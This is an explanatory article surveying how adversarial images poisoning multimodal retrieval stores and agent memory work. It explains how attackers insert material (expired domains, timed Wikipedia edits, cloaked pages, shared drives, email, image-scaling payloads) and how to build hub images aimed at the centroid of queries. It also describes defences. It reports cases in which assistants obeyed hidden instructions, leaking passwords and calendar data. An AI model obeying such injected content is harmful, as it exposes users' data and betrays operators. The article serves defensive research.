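# Poisoned images in multimodal retrieval collections and persistent agent memory

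## Retrieval systems, agent memory and the two things a poisoned image must do

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches a collection of documents, called its knowledge base, for items relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. In multimodal RAG, the knowledge base holds images as well as text, such as photographs, diagrams, captioned news pictures and screenshots of document pages. AI agents, programs in which a model plans and acts over many steps, often store records of their own past sessions and search them in much the same way.

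Both designs assume that the contents of the store are trustworthy. A poisoned image is one that an attacker places in such a store so that the system will later retrieve it, treat it as evidence, and give a wrong answer or take a wrong action. This can happen even if the user does nothing unusual and the model itself is working properly.

### How a system answers from stored pictures

In an invented example, an assistant for factory technicians has a knowledge base of several thousand photographs of machines. A technician asks, "What colour is the shut-off valve on pump 4?" The valve is red, and one of the photographs shows it.

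Before any question arrives, the system runs every photograph through an embedding model, a neural network that turns an input into a vector (a long list of numbers). Training has shaped the network so that inputs with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The technician's question goes through the same model, or through a partner network that shares its training, and comes out as a vector too. The system then compares the question's vector q with each stored vector v, usually by cosine similarity:

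cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The ranking matters more than the scores themselves, because the system sorts the photographs by score and keeps the top-k, where k is a small number such as 1 or 5. Only those images go, with the question, to the generator, a vision-language model that reads both and writes the answer, so the rest of the collection doesn't affect that answer.

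Retrieval systems differ in what they compare with the question. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, tested two common arrangements. In caption-based retrieval, a model writes a caption for every image, and the search matches the question against the captions. In shared-embedding retrieval, a text encoder and an image encoder place questions and images in the same embedding space, so a typed question can match an image directly. In both pipelines, only the image went on to the generator, so a caption can determine which image is retrieved even though the generator never receives it. An attacker can exploit this because a caption written before anyone has asked a question may well omit the detail on which a later answer depends.

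A third arrangement indexes documents as pictures of their pages. According to *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025), developers like it because ordinary PDF pipelines either ignore charts and tables or rely on character recognition to extract their text, while a screenshot keeps everything. Page-screenshot stores also use shared-embedding retrieval, though some page retrievers keep many vectors per page and score them with MaxSim, which finds the best-matching part of the page for each part of the question and adds up the match scores. The practical difference is that one image holds the page's words, figures and layout, with no separate text to inspect.

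The question can also include a picture. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems in which the user submits an image with a question ("Which building is shown in the attached photo?") and every stored entry pairs an image with a text.

### Stores that an agent writes for itself

Agent memory fills up by itself, unlike the library in the factory example, where somebody had to add the photographs. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 297 memory designs, defines agent memory as state that derives from earlier observation or experience, persists beyond the instant that produced it, and later affects reasoning, output or action. By this definition, an image that an agent processes once and discards is only an observation.

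In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) describe how agent memory works. Each turn of a conversation consists of the user's message, the agent's reply and sometimes an image. In the simplest case, an encoder turns all of this into one vector, and the system adds the vector and the original material to the store. When a new question comes, perhaps in a different session, the same top-k search finds the most similar past turns and passes them to the generator.

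Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, draw the contrast with RAG this way: RAG typically reads from a static collection and keeps no state between questions, whereas agent memory is persistent and the system goes on updating it. The line is not sharp. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats it as increasingly blurred, because retrieval systems have themselves become more dynamic. For security, though, the question of who writes to the store seems to matter more than the label. An agent that saves what it encounters will save an attacker's picture too, and the attacker needs no access to the store, only a way of getting the picture in front of the agent. (What the agent saves may be the raw image, or only a caption, a summary, a graph entry or a short fact, and this choice of memory format bears on how long an attack survives.)

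### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies text-only systems in which an attacker chooses a target question and a wrong answer to it, then adds a few texts to the knowledge base. Once a malicious text is in the store, it must still meet two conditions for the system to produce the wrong answer. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the top-k for the target question, since otherwise it cannot affect the output. The generation condition is that the text must lead the generator to give the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues state the second condition for the malicious text as the only context, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others. This is a useful simplification, but it does not guarantee that the text will work when the context also contains legitimate evidence.

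The pump example shows why the attacker must meet both conditions. Suppose that k is 2 and that the three best unpoisoned photographs score 0.34, 0.31 and 0.27 against the technician's question. The first photograph shows the red valve. All scores in this example are invented. An attacker who wants the answer "blue" could add one of three images.

| Attacker's image | Similarity to the question | In the top two? | Answer if shown alone | Likely answer from the system |
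|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: pump 4 from the front, valve out of view | 0.36 | Yes | No colour | Red |
| Y: close-up of a blue valve, no pump visible | 0.22 | No | Blue | Red |
| Z: pump 4 with its valve recoloured blue | 0.35 | Yes | Blue | Blue, or a muddle |

Image X ranks first in the search but doesn't help the attacker, because the generator also receives the genuine photograph. Image Y would persuade the generator but is not retrieved. Only image Z is both retrieved and persuasive, and even then the generator also receives the genuine photograph, ranked second. If k were 1, the generator would receive only Z, which would help the attacker much more. X would also do some harm in that case by displacing the genuine photograph, but the technician would get no answer rather than the attacker's.

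The two conditions can also conflict. Zou and colleagues point out that a text identical to the question would match it very closely but might still fail to produce the wrong answer, because it doesn't contain that answer. They therefore built each malicious text by joining two parts, one that makes the false claim and one that gets the text retrieved. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 texts, five such texts per question produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time when the attacker had no access to the retriever. Five texts can fill much of a short top-k list, an advantage that an attacker with one image lacks.

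An image has no obvious division between a part that gets it retrieved and a part that influences the model's output. Where entries pair an image with text, as in the systems Liu and colleagues studied, the attacker can divide these two tasks between the image and the text. In the setting Shereen and colleagues studied, a single page image has to do both.

### Perturbations, knowledge and success rates

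Image Z in the table is an ordinary edited photo, and anyone who knows the pump would spot the change. Many attacks instead use an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of small changes to pixel values that alters a model's output without a person noticing anything wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Images suit the technique because pixel values vary almost continuously. An attacker who has the embedding model can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would move the image's vector, change all the pixels a little in the useful direction, and repeat. The same procedure works on a generator, except that the attacker increases the probability of the answer they want.

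The perturbation budget, usually written ε, caps the change to any single pixel value. Shereen and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, which means that no value may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. The cap applies to each value separately, so the attacker may alter every pixel in the image. It is an imperfect proxy for invisibility, since a faint texture that disappears in a photograph of foliage may show on the white margin of a document page.

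Calculating those changes requires access to the model. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box when the attacker has little or none, with grey-box attacks in between. Papers on poisoning use these terms more loosely, so readers comparing results should check what access each one assumes. Zou and colleagues call their setting white-box when the attacker has the retriever's parameters, although the attacker never has access to the generator. Shereen and colleagues use white-box to mean access to both. Black-box attackers commonly prepare the image on a surrogate model, a public model that stands in for the victim's, and hope that the effect carries over. Others skip the calculation and have an image generator produce a misleading picture.

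Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of targeted questions on which the attack works. Zou and colleagues count a success when the system gives the answer the attacker wanted. Liang and colleagues give three figures: how often the search returns the poisoned image, how often the generator gives the attacker's answer when it receives that image, and how often both happen in the complete system. The last figure cannot exceed either of the others, and it is the one an operator needs to judge how exposed the system is. Shereen and colleagues report retrieval as a share, but for generation they give the average similarity between the system's answer and the attacker's target, so a generation value of 0.7 does not mean seven attacks in ten succeeded.

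### Attacks that look similar

An attacker can tamper with the question and leave the store alone. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HV-Attack*, perturbed the photograph that a user submits with a question, within a budget of 8/255. Their method first pushes the photograph's vector away from a description of its own content and towards that of an unrelated picture, then towards a text passage that belongs to the unrelated picture, so that the search brings back irrelevant material. They tested it on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge. With a retriever fine-tuned for the task, the share of questions for which the top five passages contained a correct answer fell from 74.63% to 31.81%. The accuracy score of BLIP-2, the vision-language model that served as generator, fell from 41.25% to 28.80%. (The paper lists the fall in retrieval as an ASR of 57.38%,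 which is the relative drop.)

These effects are large, but they depend on assumptions that favor the attacker, who has full access to the retriever and can give it one altered copy of the photograph and the generator another. Someone who tampers with a single upload would not normally have that much control. The attack also makes answers worse without letting the attacker choose what replaces them. Most importantly, it leaves the knowledge base unchanged, so the next user who submits an unaltered photograph gets the usual answer. A poisoned image in the knowledge base, by contrast, can mislead everyone whose question retrieves it.

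Corrupted training data also has lasting effects, but it acts through the model's parameters. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack that inserts or modifies some of the examples from which a model learns. A poisoned image in a store does not change those parameters. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) represents an agent's output as a function with fixed parameters θ, applied to the current situation and to whatever the search returns from memory, and the attacker changes only the memory. The effect can therefore begin as soon as the system indexes the image, without a training run. Finding and deleting the image should also end the effect, unless the system has already copied its content into other records.

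Poisoning is harder to distinguish from prompt injection. In what NIST calls indirect prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in material that a model will process, such as a web page, and the model follows it as though it came from a legitimate source. A poisoned image can also carry an instruction, though many carry only false evidence. The useful distinction is how long the effect lasts. An instruction on a web page ordinarily affects only the session in which the agent reads that page, but if the agent saves what it read, the instruction can affect later sessions. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) raises this concern about automatic memory writes, which can make a temporary injection permanent.

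### What a lasting attack requires

An attacker who wants a lasting effect must succeed at several steps, and failing any one of them stops the attack. The image must first get into the store, through an upload, a crawled web page, a shared folder or an agent that saves what it encounters. It must then rank among the top-k results for questions people ask. The attacker has to guess how those questions will be worded, unless the image is a hub image, whose vector lies close to those of many unrelated questions. Once retrieved, the image must control the output, often alongside unpoisoned images that contradict it. The effect must last as the system adds new material and the agent condenses or discards old records. It must also carry over to embedding models and generators the attacker has never seen, because operators need not disclose which ones they use. Finally, the image must get past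 the operator's defences, from checks on incoming files to checks on the finished answer.

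## How an attacker's image enters a knowledge base, web index or shared drive

Most experiments on poisoned stores begin with the poisoned item already inside, which leaves open how an attacker would put it there. *ToxicRAG* (2026), an attack on text systems that adds one document per target question, states this assumption more openly than most. It assumes the attacker can append documents to the collection and treats whether any real deployment would allow that as "outside the scope of the evaluation".

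*TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that FAISS, a library for searching vectors, doesn't track who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding system has to handle this, and such systems differ widely. A store built from a public wiki accepts text from anyone with a browser, while a store of scanned maintenance manuals might accept files from only two administrators.

### Expired domains, image hosts and timed edits

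In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that many earlier studies of training data simply assumed an attacker could modify a dataset, and they tested that assumption. Many image datasets contain only web links and captions, because the images are too large or too legally risky to redistribute. Everyone who uses such a dataset downloads the images from whoever controls the links at the time. If a domain name lapses, whoever buys it can replace the original image with a new one.

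At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains that had hosted some of the images. That is about 40,000 images, and an attack on a knowledge base may need only one. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset they studied, returned an error for every request, and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

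The same trick works on a knowledge base only if the operator keeps links. An operator who copies each picture at the start has nothing to fear from a later change of ownership, at least until the next crawl. The worst design would compute a picture's vector once, keep the link, and fetch the picture again whenever a question calls for it. A new owner of the link would then inherit the old picture's place in the rankings, so the attacker would meet the retrieval condition without any effort and could concentrate on misleading the generator. (This is an inference from how the parts fit together. Carlini and colleagues did not test retrieval systems.)

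An operator can detect a changed image by checking its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. Six of the datasets published hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. But images also change for harmless reasons, since site owners routinely resize or re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. An operator who enforced the hashes would discard most of the collection to keep out a rare attacker.

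An attacker who breaks into a server that hosts other people's images gets the same power without waiting for a domain to lapse. Bouzidi and colleagues name two ways into an agent's memory: a compromised content delivery network (the servers that pass copies of a site's images to its visitors) and a malicious software component that intercepts images between the camera and the agent. They consider both plausible, but their experiments start with images that have already been altered. Breaking into such a server is a crime with the usual obstacles, so it seems a less likely route than those that need no break-in.

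Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers revert bad edits, often within minutes. But datasets built from Wikipedia use periodic snapshots, which keep whatever each article contained when the copying program reached it. Carlini and colleagues found that the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and that the program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so they could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of reversions took longer than an hour. From the snapshot timing and the reversion times, they estimated that an attacker could have got bad edits into the snapshots of 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% across other languages. For ethical reasons, they made no edits, and they concede that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below those figures.

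A retrieval system that reads the live site would show the false edit for minutes, but one built from the snapshot would keep it until the next rebuild, long after the volunteer had fixed the article. The estimate is for edits to articles, though, and the study did not measure how quickly editors catch a subtly altered photograph.

### Pages the attacker owns, and pages that take contributions

The simplest way to get something into a web index is to publish it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* is the largest count so far of who publishes text that instructs AI systems to abandon their task. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched for such text in 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 release of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), and confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages. Site operators had planted 80.6% of them on their own sites. Another 17.6%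 were in material that platforms host for others, such as job postings and marketplace listings, and 1.8% were in users' comments and similar posts.

Many of the people responsible were not attackers in the usual sense. Across all their sources, Khodayari and colleagues classed about 4,100 instances as attempts to stop machines from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 as traps for detecting bots. Attackers can use the same routes, however. If a shopping assistant searches marketplace listings that include sellers' descriptions and pictures, every seller can add text and images to its knowledge base.

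Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already carried an injection then. This overstates how long planted material lasts, because a count taken on one day over-represents material that lasts. By January 2026, about three months after the crawl, roughly 34% of the instructions embedded in page elements had gone, as listings closed and forms changed. A site owner's own page can last for years, but a fake listing probably won't.

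A web page can be online without appearing in search results. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, shows how an attacker can get a page into those results. Tenable's researchers built websites on invented niche topics, including a humorous page about their own team, so that few other pages would compete for the relevant question. A page containing only an injected instruction would have been less likely to be indexed, so they showed ordinary visitors an ordinary page and served the instruction only when they recognised ChatGPT's browser. Once the site was indexed as relevant to the topic, a user who simply asked ChatGPT about the team received an answer that the attacker controlled.

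Tenable also planted instructions in the comment section of a blog it had made, and ChatGPT followed them when asked for a summary. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities, but several of the demonstrations still worked on the newer GPT-5 when it published. (One of them went on to plant a false memory in the assistant, so that the effect outlived the conversation.)

Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two criminal campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that planted instructions for AI agents in web pages. In one, a fake documentation page told coding agents to fix an error by paying $3 to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet for a licence key. In the other, a site imitating a cryptocurrency tracker told agents to treat it as the authoritative one. Google reported in April 2026 that malicious injections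 in the Common Crawl web archive had risen 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of the injections it found were crude, and the archive leaves out most social media.

### Shared drives, email and insiders

Fewer people can add files to a company's internal collection than to the public web, and their files are trusted more. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists internal wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party material as the private counterparts of the public web. This trust is a weakness because many files stored internally come from outside the company.

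The best-known demonstration dates from August 2025. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, researchers hid instructions in a document, in white text one pixel high, and had a user upload it to a ChatGPT account connected to Google Drive. When asked to summarise the document, ChatGPT searched the drive for passwords to software services and leaked them. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attack also worked if someone shared the file to the user's drive, where an unrelated request about a meeting could trigger it. OpenAI quickly patched the vulnerability, and the attack could only extract small amounts of data. But the patch fixed one exploit, and drives will probably continue to let people share files with strangers. Shared drives also have no volunteer editors to remove a malicious file, so it stays until someone deletes it.

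Email is even more open, since anyone who has the address can send a message. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports a demonstration by the security company Radware in which ChatGPT followed instructions hidden in an email when the user asked for help with Gmail. Another version used a malicious file, which the user had to give to ChatGPT. That requirement is an obstacle, but a small one for an attacker who can disguise the file as a plausible invoice.

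The attacker may also be an insider. Zenity Labs describes a hypothetical insider who poisons every document they can reach, or sends colleagues long, legitimate-looking files in the hope that they will ask an assistant to read them. An insider passes every check on who may write to the collection, and may know which questions colleagues ask. Shereen and colleagues also name insiders as a route into collections of page screenshots. Neither source cites a case in which an insider has done this.

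### What happens to the picture on the way in

A system rarely stores an image exactly as it arrived. It may crop, shrink, compress or caption the image, or discard it as a near-duplicate. The gradient methods in the previous section assume that the model receives the exact pixels the attacker computed, and each of these steps makes that less likely.

Ordinary JPEG compression can introduce errors about as large as the changes a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows, and it discards fine detail, where much of a perturbation tends to lie. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels together, and cropping shifts the pattern against the grid of patches into which a vision model divides its input. An attacker can prepare for known steps by including them in the optimisation, but usually has to guess which ones the operator applies. These steps don't hinder an attacker who has only recoloured a valve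 in the picture, because the valve keeps its new colour after compression.

If the captioning model describes what a person would see, a hidden perturbation leaves no trace in the caption and cannot affect retrieval in a system that searches only captions. If the perturbation fools the captioning model, the false description is stored as text. Bouzidi and colleagues tried to cause this by adding a term to their loss that pulls the altered picture towards the attacker's caption, so that the model writing the memory would describe the picture in the attacker's terms.

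Deduplication may not keep a poisoned image out. Software that looks for exact copies will treat a perturbed photograph as new. Software that looks for visual similarity may recognise it as a near-copy of a genuine photograph already in the store, but if its rule is to keep the newer or larger file, it may drop the genuine one.

Processing can also reveal a hidden payload, as the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated in 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. When a system shrinks a picture, it computes each new pixel as an unevenly weighted mix of several old ones. An attacker who knows the scaling method can make a large picture that looks harmless at full size but shows legible instructions once shrunk. In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Google's Gemini command-line tool, which showed no preview. The model followed the instructions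 in the small version and sent the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The tool's configuration made this easier by approving such actions automatically. The technique also worked on five other products and interfaces, including Google Assistant on a phone and Gemini's web interface, but Trail of Bits had to work out each system's scaling method first.

A user uploaded these pictures in a single session, without a knowledge base. In a knowledge base, if a moderator approves the full-size picture and the system shrinks it afterwards, the model never sees the version the moderator approved. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads so that no scaling is needed, or else showing people exactly what the model receives.

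Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the same 100 web pages containing injected instructions, in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models obeyed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text and 1.1% when they received HTML, apparently because removing the code also removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. Storing pages as screenshots would instead exclude about 70% of the injections in that study, because they sat in places that a browser never draws, such as comments and metadata.

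### Whether write access is a fair assumption

These papers do assume the hard part, which is getting the attacker's content into the collection, but this matters less than it first appears because the access they assume is modest. Shereen and colleagues give their attacker one image, plus sample questions and page images of the same kind as the target's. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) allows six exploratory questions to the system, one added document, and a final question to check whether the attack worked. *Confundo* (2026) allows no questions, so the attacker prepares documents and waits for the system to collect them.

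An attacker can add one item through any of the routes above. Whether the attacker can guess the questions varies much more between routes, as the table shows. The table's entries are inferences from how each route works, and nobody has measured them.

| Route | How many items an attacker can place | How well the attacker can guess the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edit | A few, before a ban | Fairly well, from the article's subject |
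| Attacker's own website | As many as the attacker cares to publish | Well, if the topic is obscure |
| Listing or comment | A few per account | Fairly well, from the product or post |
| Expired domain | Every picture the domain hosted | Roughly, from the published captions |
| Shared file or email | A few per recipient | Poorly from outside, well from inside |
| Tampered image host | Every picture that passes through | Poorly |

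None of these routes gives the attacker the victim's embedding model or generator, and the strongest results depend on having both. They also don't guarantee a small collection. The two stores that Shereen and colleagues attacked held 1,000 and 1,538 page images, while a web index holds billions, which is why Tenable chose a subject with no competitors. It seems fair to assume that an attacker has write access to any store that collects from the open web or accepts files from outside, but less fair for a curated archive with few contributors. It is much less fair to assume that an attacker with easy access also has full knowledge of the models, unless the attacker is an insider or the operator uses public models and discloses which ones.

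The confirmed real-world cases above all used text rather than images. So did the promotional campaigns described in Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), in which 31 companies tried to write themselves into assistants' memories through links. The Zenity Labs demonstration used an image only to get data out, by having ChatGPT load a picture from a web address that contained the data. The closest real-world example to a poisoned image is a scam advertisement found by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A single page tried 24 times to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. One attempt put the words inside an SVG image file, and another had the browser draw them as a picture, which some scrapers convert back into text. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

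That record is weaker evidence about images than it seems, because hardly anyone has looked for malicious ones. Khodayari and colleagues searched only for text and note that they would have missed injections aimed at agents that read screenshots. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different images. They found one, and its new owner was serving advertisements.

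## Hub images that are retrieved for many unrelated queries

A hub image is retrieved for many unrelated queries, so an attacker has to guess much less about what people will ask. Some items act as hubs even when no attacker is involved.

### Why some items are near everything

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) give the standard account of hubness in *Hubs in Space*. For each point x in a set, they count how many other points have x among their k nearest neighbours, and call this count N_k(x). Its average is always k, because every point has exactly k nearest neighbours. In two or three dimensions, most counts stay near that average. As the number of dimensions grows, a few points (the hubs) appear in far more neighbour lists than average, and many others appear in none. With 10,000 random points and k set to 5, the skewness of the counts (0 for a symmetric distribution) rose from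 0.12 in 3 dimensions to 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Embedding models commonly use several hundred dimensions.

An image becomes a hub because of where its embedding lies. In many dimensions, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the mean of the data, roughly in a shell, and almost none lie near the mean itself. A point slightly closer to the mean than the rest is also slightly closer to nearly all the other points, so it is well placed to be retrieved for many queries. This advantage grows with the number of dimensions. Real collections fall into clusters, and their hubs tend to lie near cluster centres.

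Cosine similarity produces no hubs when points spread evenly in every direction around the origin, because the mean then has no direction to be close to. Embeddings are not spread this way. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) found an average similarity of 0.219 between one random caption and the others in ImageBind, an encoder for text, images, audio and three other kinds of input, so captions lean in a shared direction whatever they describe. Hubs also appear in working systems. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021) studied four leading models for finding videos from typed descriptions, and each model returned a few videos extremely often and others never.

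### Aiming a picture at the middle of the questions

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could move a picture of their choice into that empty middle. Their main setting gives the attacker the embedding model and a small sample of queries, 100 by default, but no knowledge of the other pictures in the store. The attacker first scales each query's vector q_i to length 1 and averages them into a centroid:

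c = (1/n) Σ q_i / ‖q_i‖

The attacker then takes any picture x, such as an advertisement, and looks for a perturbation δ that brings its vector as close as possible to the centroid without exceeding the perturbation budget. Here E is the image encoder:

maximise cos(E(x + δ), c), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The budget was 16/255, twice the one Shereen and colleagues used, and the search took 1,000 small steps.

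The centroid c is a good target because, for any vector h of length 1, the average cosine similarity between h and the sample queries is h · c. This average is highest when h points in the direction of c. New queries from the same source will have nearly the same centroid, so their average similarity to this h will be nearly as high.

In an invented three-dimensional example, the first two coordinates represent the subject of a caption or photograph, and the third is 0.6 for every caption and −0.6 for every photograph. The attacker's four sample captions are (0.8, 0, 0.6), (−0.8, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). Their subjects cancel out, so the centroid is (0, 0, 0.6), which points in the direction (0, 0, 1). A user then types a caption that the attacker has never seen, with the vector (0.48, 0.64, 0.6).

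| Item in the store | Vector | Similarity to the unseen caption |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph it describes | (0.48, 0.64, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| A photograph of something else | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.02 |
| Hub exactly at the centroid's direction | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 |
| Hub that stopped short of it | (−0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.44 |

Before the attack, the search works because the right photograph scores higher than the wrong one. Both hubs outscore the right photograph. The hub that stopped short would outscore the right photograph even for the caption least similar to that hub, (0.8, 0, 0.6), by 0.35 to 0.28.

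Measurements in ImageBind show the same pattern. An image and its own caption have an average similarity of 0.311, while the centre of all the captions has an average similarity of 0.454 to them. The perturbed images did not quite reach that centre, but their average similarity to the captions was 0.392, so they scored higher on average than the correct image despite matching no caption in particular.

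An item with a high average similarity to queries may not rank first for every query, because another stored item may happen to be an unusually good match. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the centre of a text collection ranks first when the data vary in enough directions relative to the logarithm of the collection's size, so the hub weakens slowly as the collection grows. On real text embeddings, the chance that the centre of the whole collection was a query's nearest neighbour fell as the collection grew from 100 to 100,000 items. The centres of small clusters of about 100 items remained effective hubs at every size.

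### Results on captions, sound and birds

The main test used MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, with 5,000 images in the store and 25,000 captions as queries. Zhang and colleagues made 100 hubs, each from 100 random captions, and tested them one at a time. On average, a hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, while the most common natural hub in the same store ranked first for 102.

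They also tried using captions to search for sound clips and photographs to search for photographs. The shares below are for ImageBind and count only retrieval.

| Task | Store | Hub ranked first | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption to image (MS COCO) | 5,000 photographs | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| Caption to sound (AudioCaps) | 816 clips | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| Photograph to photograph (CUB-200-2011) | 200 birds, one per species | 5.5% | 87.7% |

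The top-ten result for birds looks better than it is, since ten images are a twentieth of the whole store. The weak first-place result is more informative. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to embeddings clustering by type of input. In ImageBind, two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, while a random image and a random caption have only 0.014. When the query is a photograph, the genuine matches are already close to it, so a hub must beat high scores. Even the right photograph is some way from a typed query, which makes it easier for a hub to outrank. Text can also act as a hub. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026), in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, found a single text that matched many images as well as or better than their human-written captions.

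The hub's success depended more on the attacker's choice of target than on the perturbation budget. The hub ranked first for 62.8% of captions at a budget of 8/255, 85.1% at the default of 16/255, and 91.5% at 64/255. The share was only 11.8% when the attacker aimed at the medoid, which is the real query closest to all the others, instead of at the point in the middle of the queries, where no real query lies.

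The attack also works better when the attacker's sample resembles the real queries. Hubs made from captions of short videos ranked first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, those made from sound captions for 10.6%, and those made from the bird data for 4.8%. These rates are far higher than any natural hub's but well below 85%, and an attacker outside the organisation will more often have only a sample that differs from the real queries. MS COCO captions are also unusually uniform because they are short descriptions of everyday scenes. Questions to a maintenance assistant may not share a centre with any data the attacker can download.

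Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database, publishes a sample application for finding images with an image. It uses a proprietary variant of CLIP, the widely used image and text encoder, so Zhang and colleagues prepared their hubs on a public version and tested them on the bird photographs. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and reached the top five for 31.7%. A random picture would reach the top five about 2.5% of the time. With full access to a similar public model the figure was 61%, so not having the exact encoder cost the attacker about half the effect. (Elsewhere in the study, hubs carried over well only between encoders of similar design, and Shereen and colleagues found that universal page images failed on newer page retrievers.)

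### Hubs for everything and hubs for one topic

The attacker wants all these hubs returned for as many queries as possible. A concept-specific hub uses the same two formulas, but the sample contains only queries about one subject, so the centroid lies at the center of those queries. Zhang and colleagues chose subjects both by a shared word such as "cars" and by grouping the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning.

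The cluster hubs ranked first for every caption in their cluster, while the word hubs ranked first for 28.6% of the captions containing their word. This difference makes sense because captions that share a word can describe quite different scenes, so they don't form a tight cluster. However, the cluster hubs also ranked first for 8.6% of other captions, compared with 0.2% for the word hubs.

The perfect score for clusters is a best case, since the clusters averaged only 25 captions and each hub seems to have been tested on the captions that went into it. In a fairer test, each hub was built from another dataset's captions within a mixed cluster and then tested on the MS COCO captions in that cluster. Hubs from video captions ranked first for 91.1% of these captions, hubs from sound captions for 96.7% and hubs from the bird data for 71.6%. An attacker who knows the subject of the queries but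 not their wording would therefore do much better with a topic hub than with a universal one.

Zhang and colleagues call a hub image rational if it still carries a meaning for people, such as an advertisement or a piece of misinformation, and reckless if it only clogs the search results. A reckless hub is stronger because there is no limit on how much the image can be altered, but it can look like noise, so it is easier to spot. Zhang and colleagues test only rational hubs, reasoning that someone stands to profit from them.

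Li and colleagues go further with an attack that doesn't derive its vectors from content. The attacker computes vectors near the centres of thousands of clusters in a text collection, inserts them directly, and then attaches arbitrary text. This requires a way to write vectors, and one that Li and colleagues propose is to republish a popular dataset that comes with precomputed embeddings. In three such datasets, the malicious entries made up more than 71% of the top-ten results. Recomputing the embeddings from the files would remove these vectors, because they were not produced from the attached text. A perturbed image would survive recomputation if the encoder stayed the same.

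### Corrections designed for natural hubs

Search engineers have worked on natural hubs for years, and the obvious hope is that the same corrections will stop planted ones. The method that Zhang and colleagues tested most closely is querybank normalisation, from Bogolin and colleagues. The operator keeps a bank of typical queries b_1 to b_N and measures how similar each stored image g is to all of them. An image that is similar to everything in the bank has its scores marked down:

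adjusted score = exp(β · sim(q, g)) / Σ exp(β · sim(b_i, g))

Here β sets the strength of the correction. In the three-dimensional example, the bank consists of the four sample captions and β is 5. The hub at the centroid has a similarity of 0.6 to the unseen caption and to all four captions in the bank, so its adjusted score is 0.25. The right photograph is less similar to the unseen caption but is close to almost nothing in the bank, so its adjusted score is 1.23 and it now ranks above the hub.

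Bogolin and colleagues noticed that this correction can make search worse if the bank covers the collection poorly. Their version therefore applies it only when the top result is an image that already came first for some query in the bank.

The correction worked against universal hubs on MS COCO. The share of captions for which the hub ranked first fell from 85.1% to zero, and the right photograph ranked first for 49.7% of captions, slightly more than in the clean store without correction. The correction did little against concept-specific hubs. Word hubs still ranked first for 22.9% of their target captions, down from 28.6%, and cluster hubs for 95.3%, down from 100%. The bank holds typical queries, few of them about the attacker's subject, so the correction treats a concept-specific hub much like an ordinary image.

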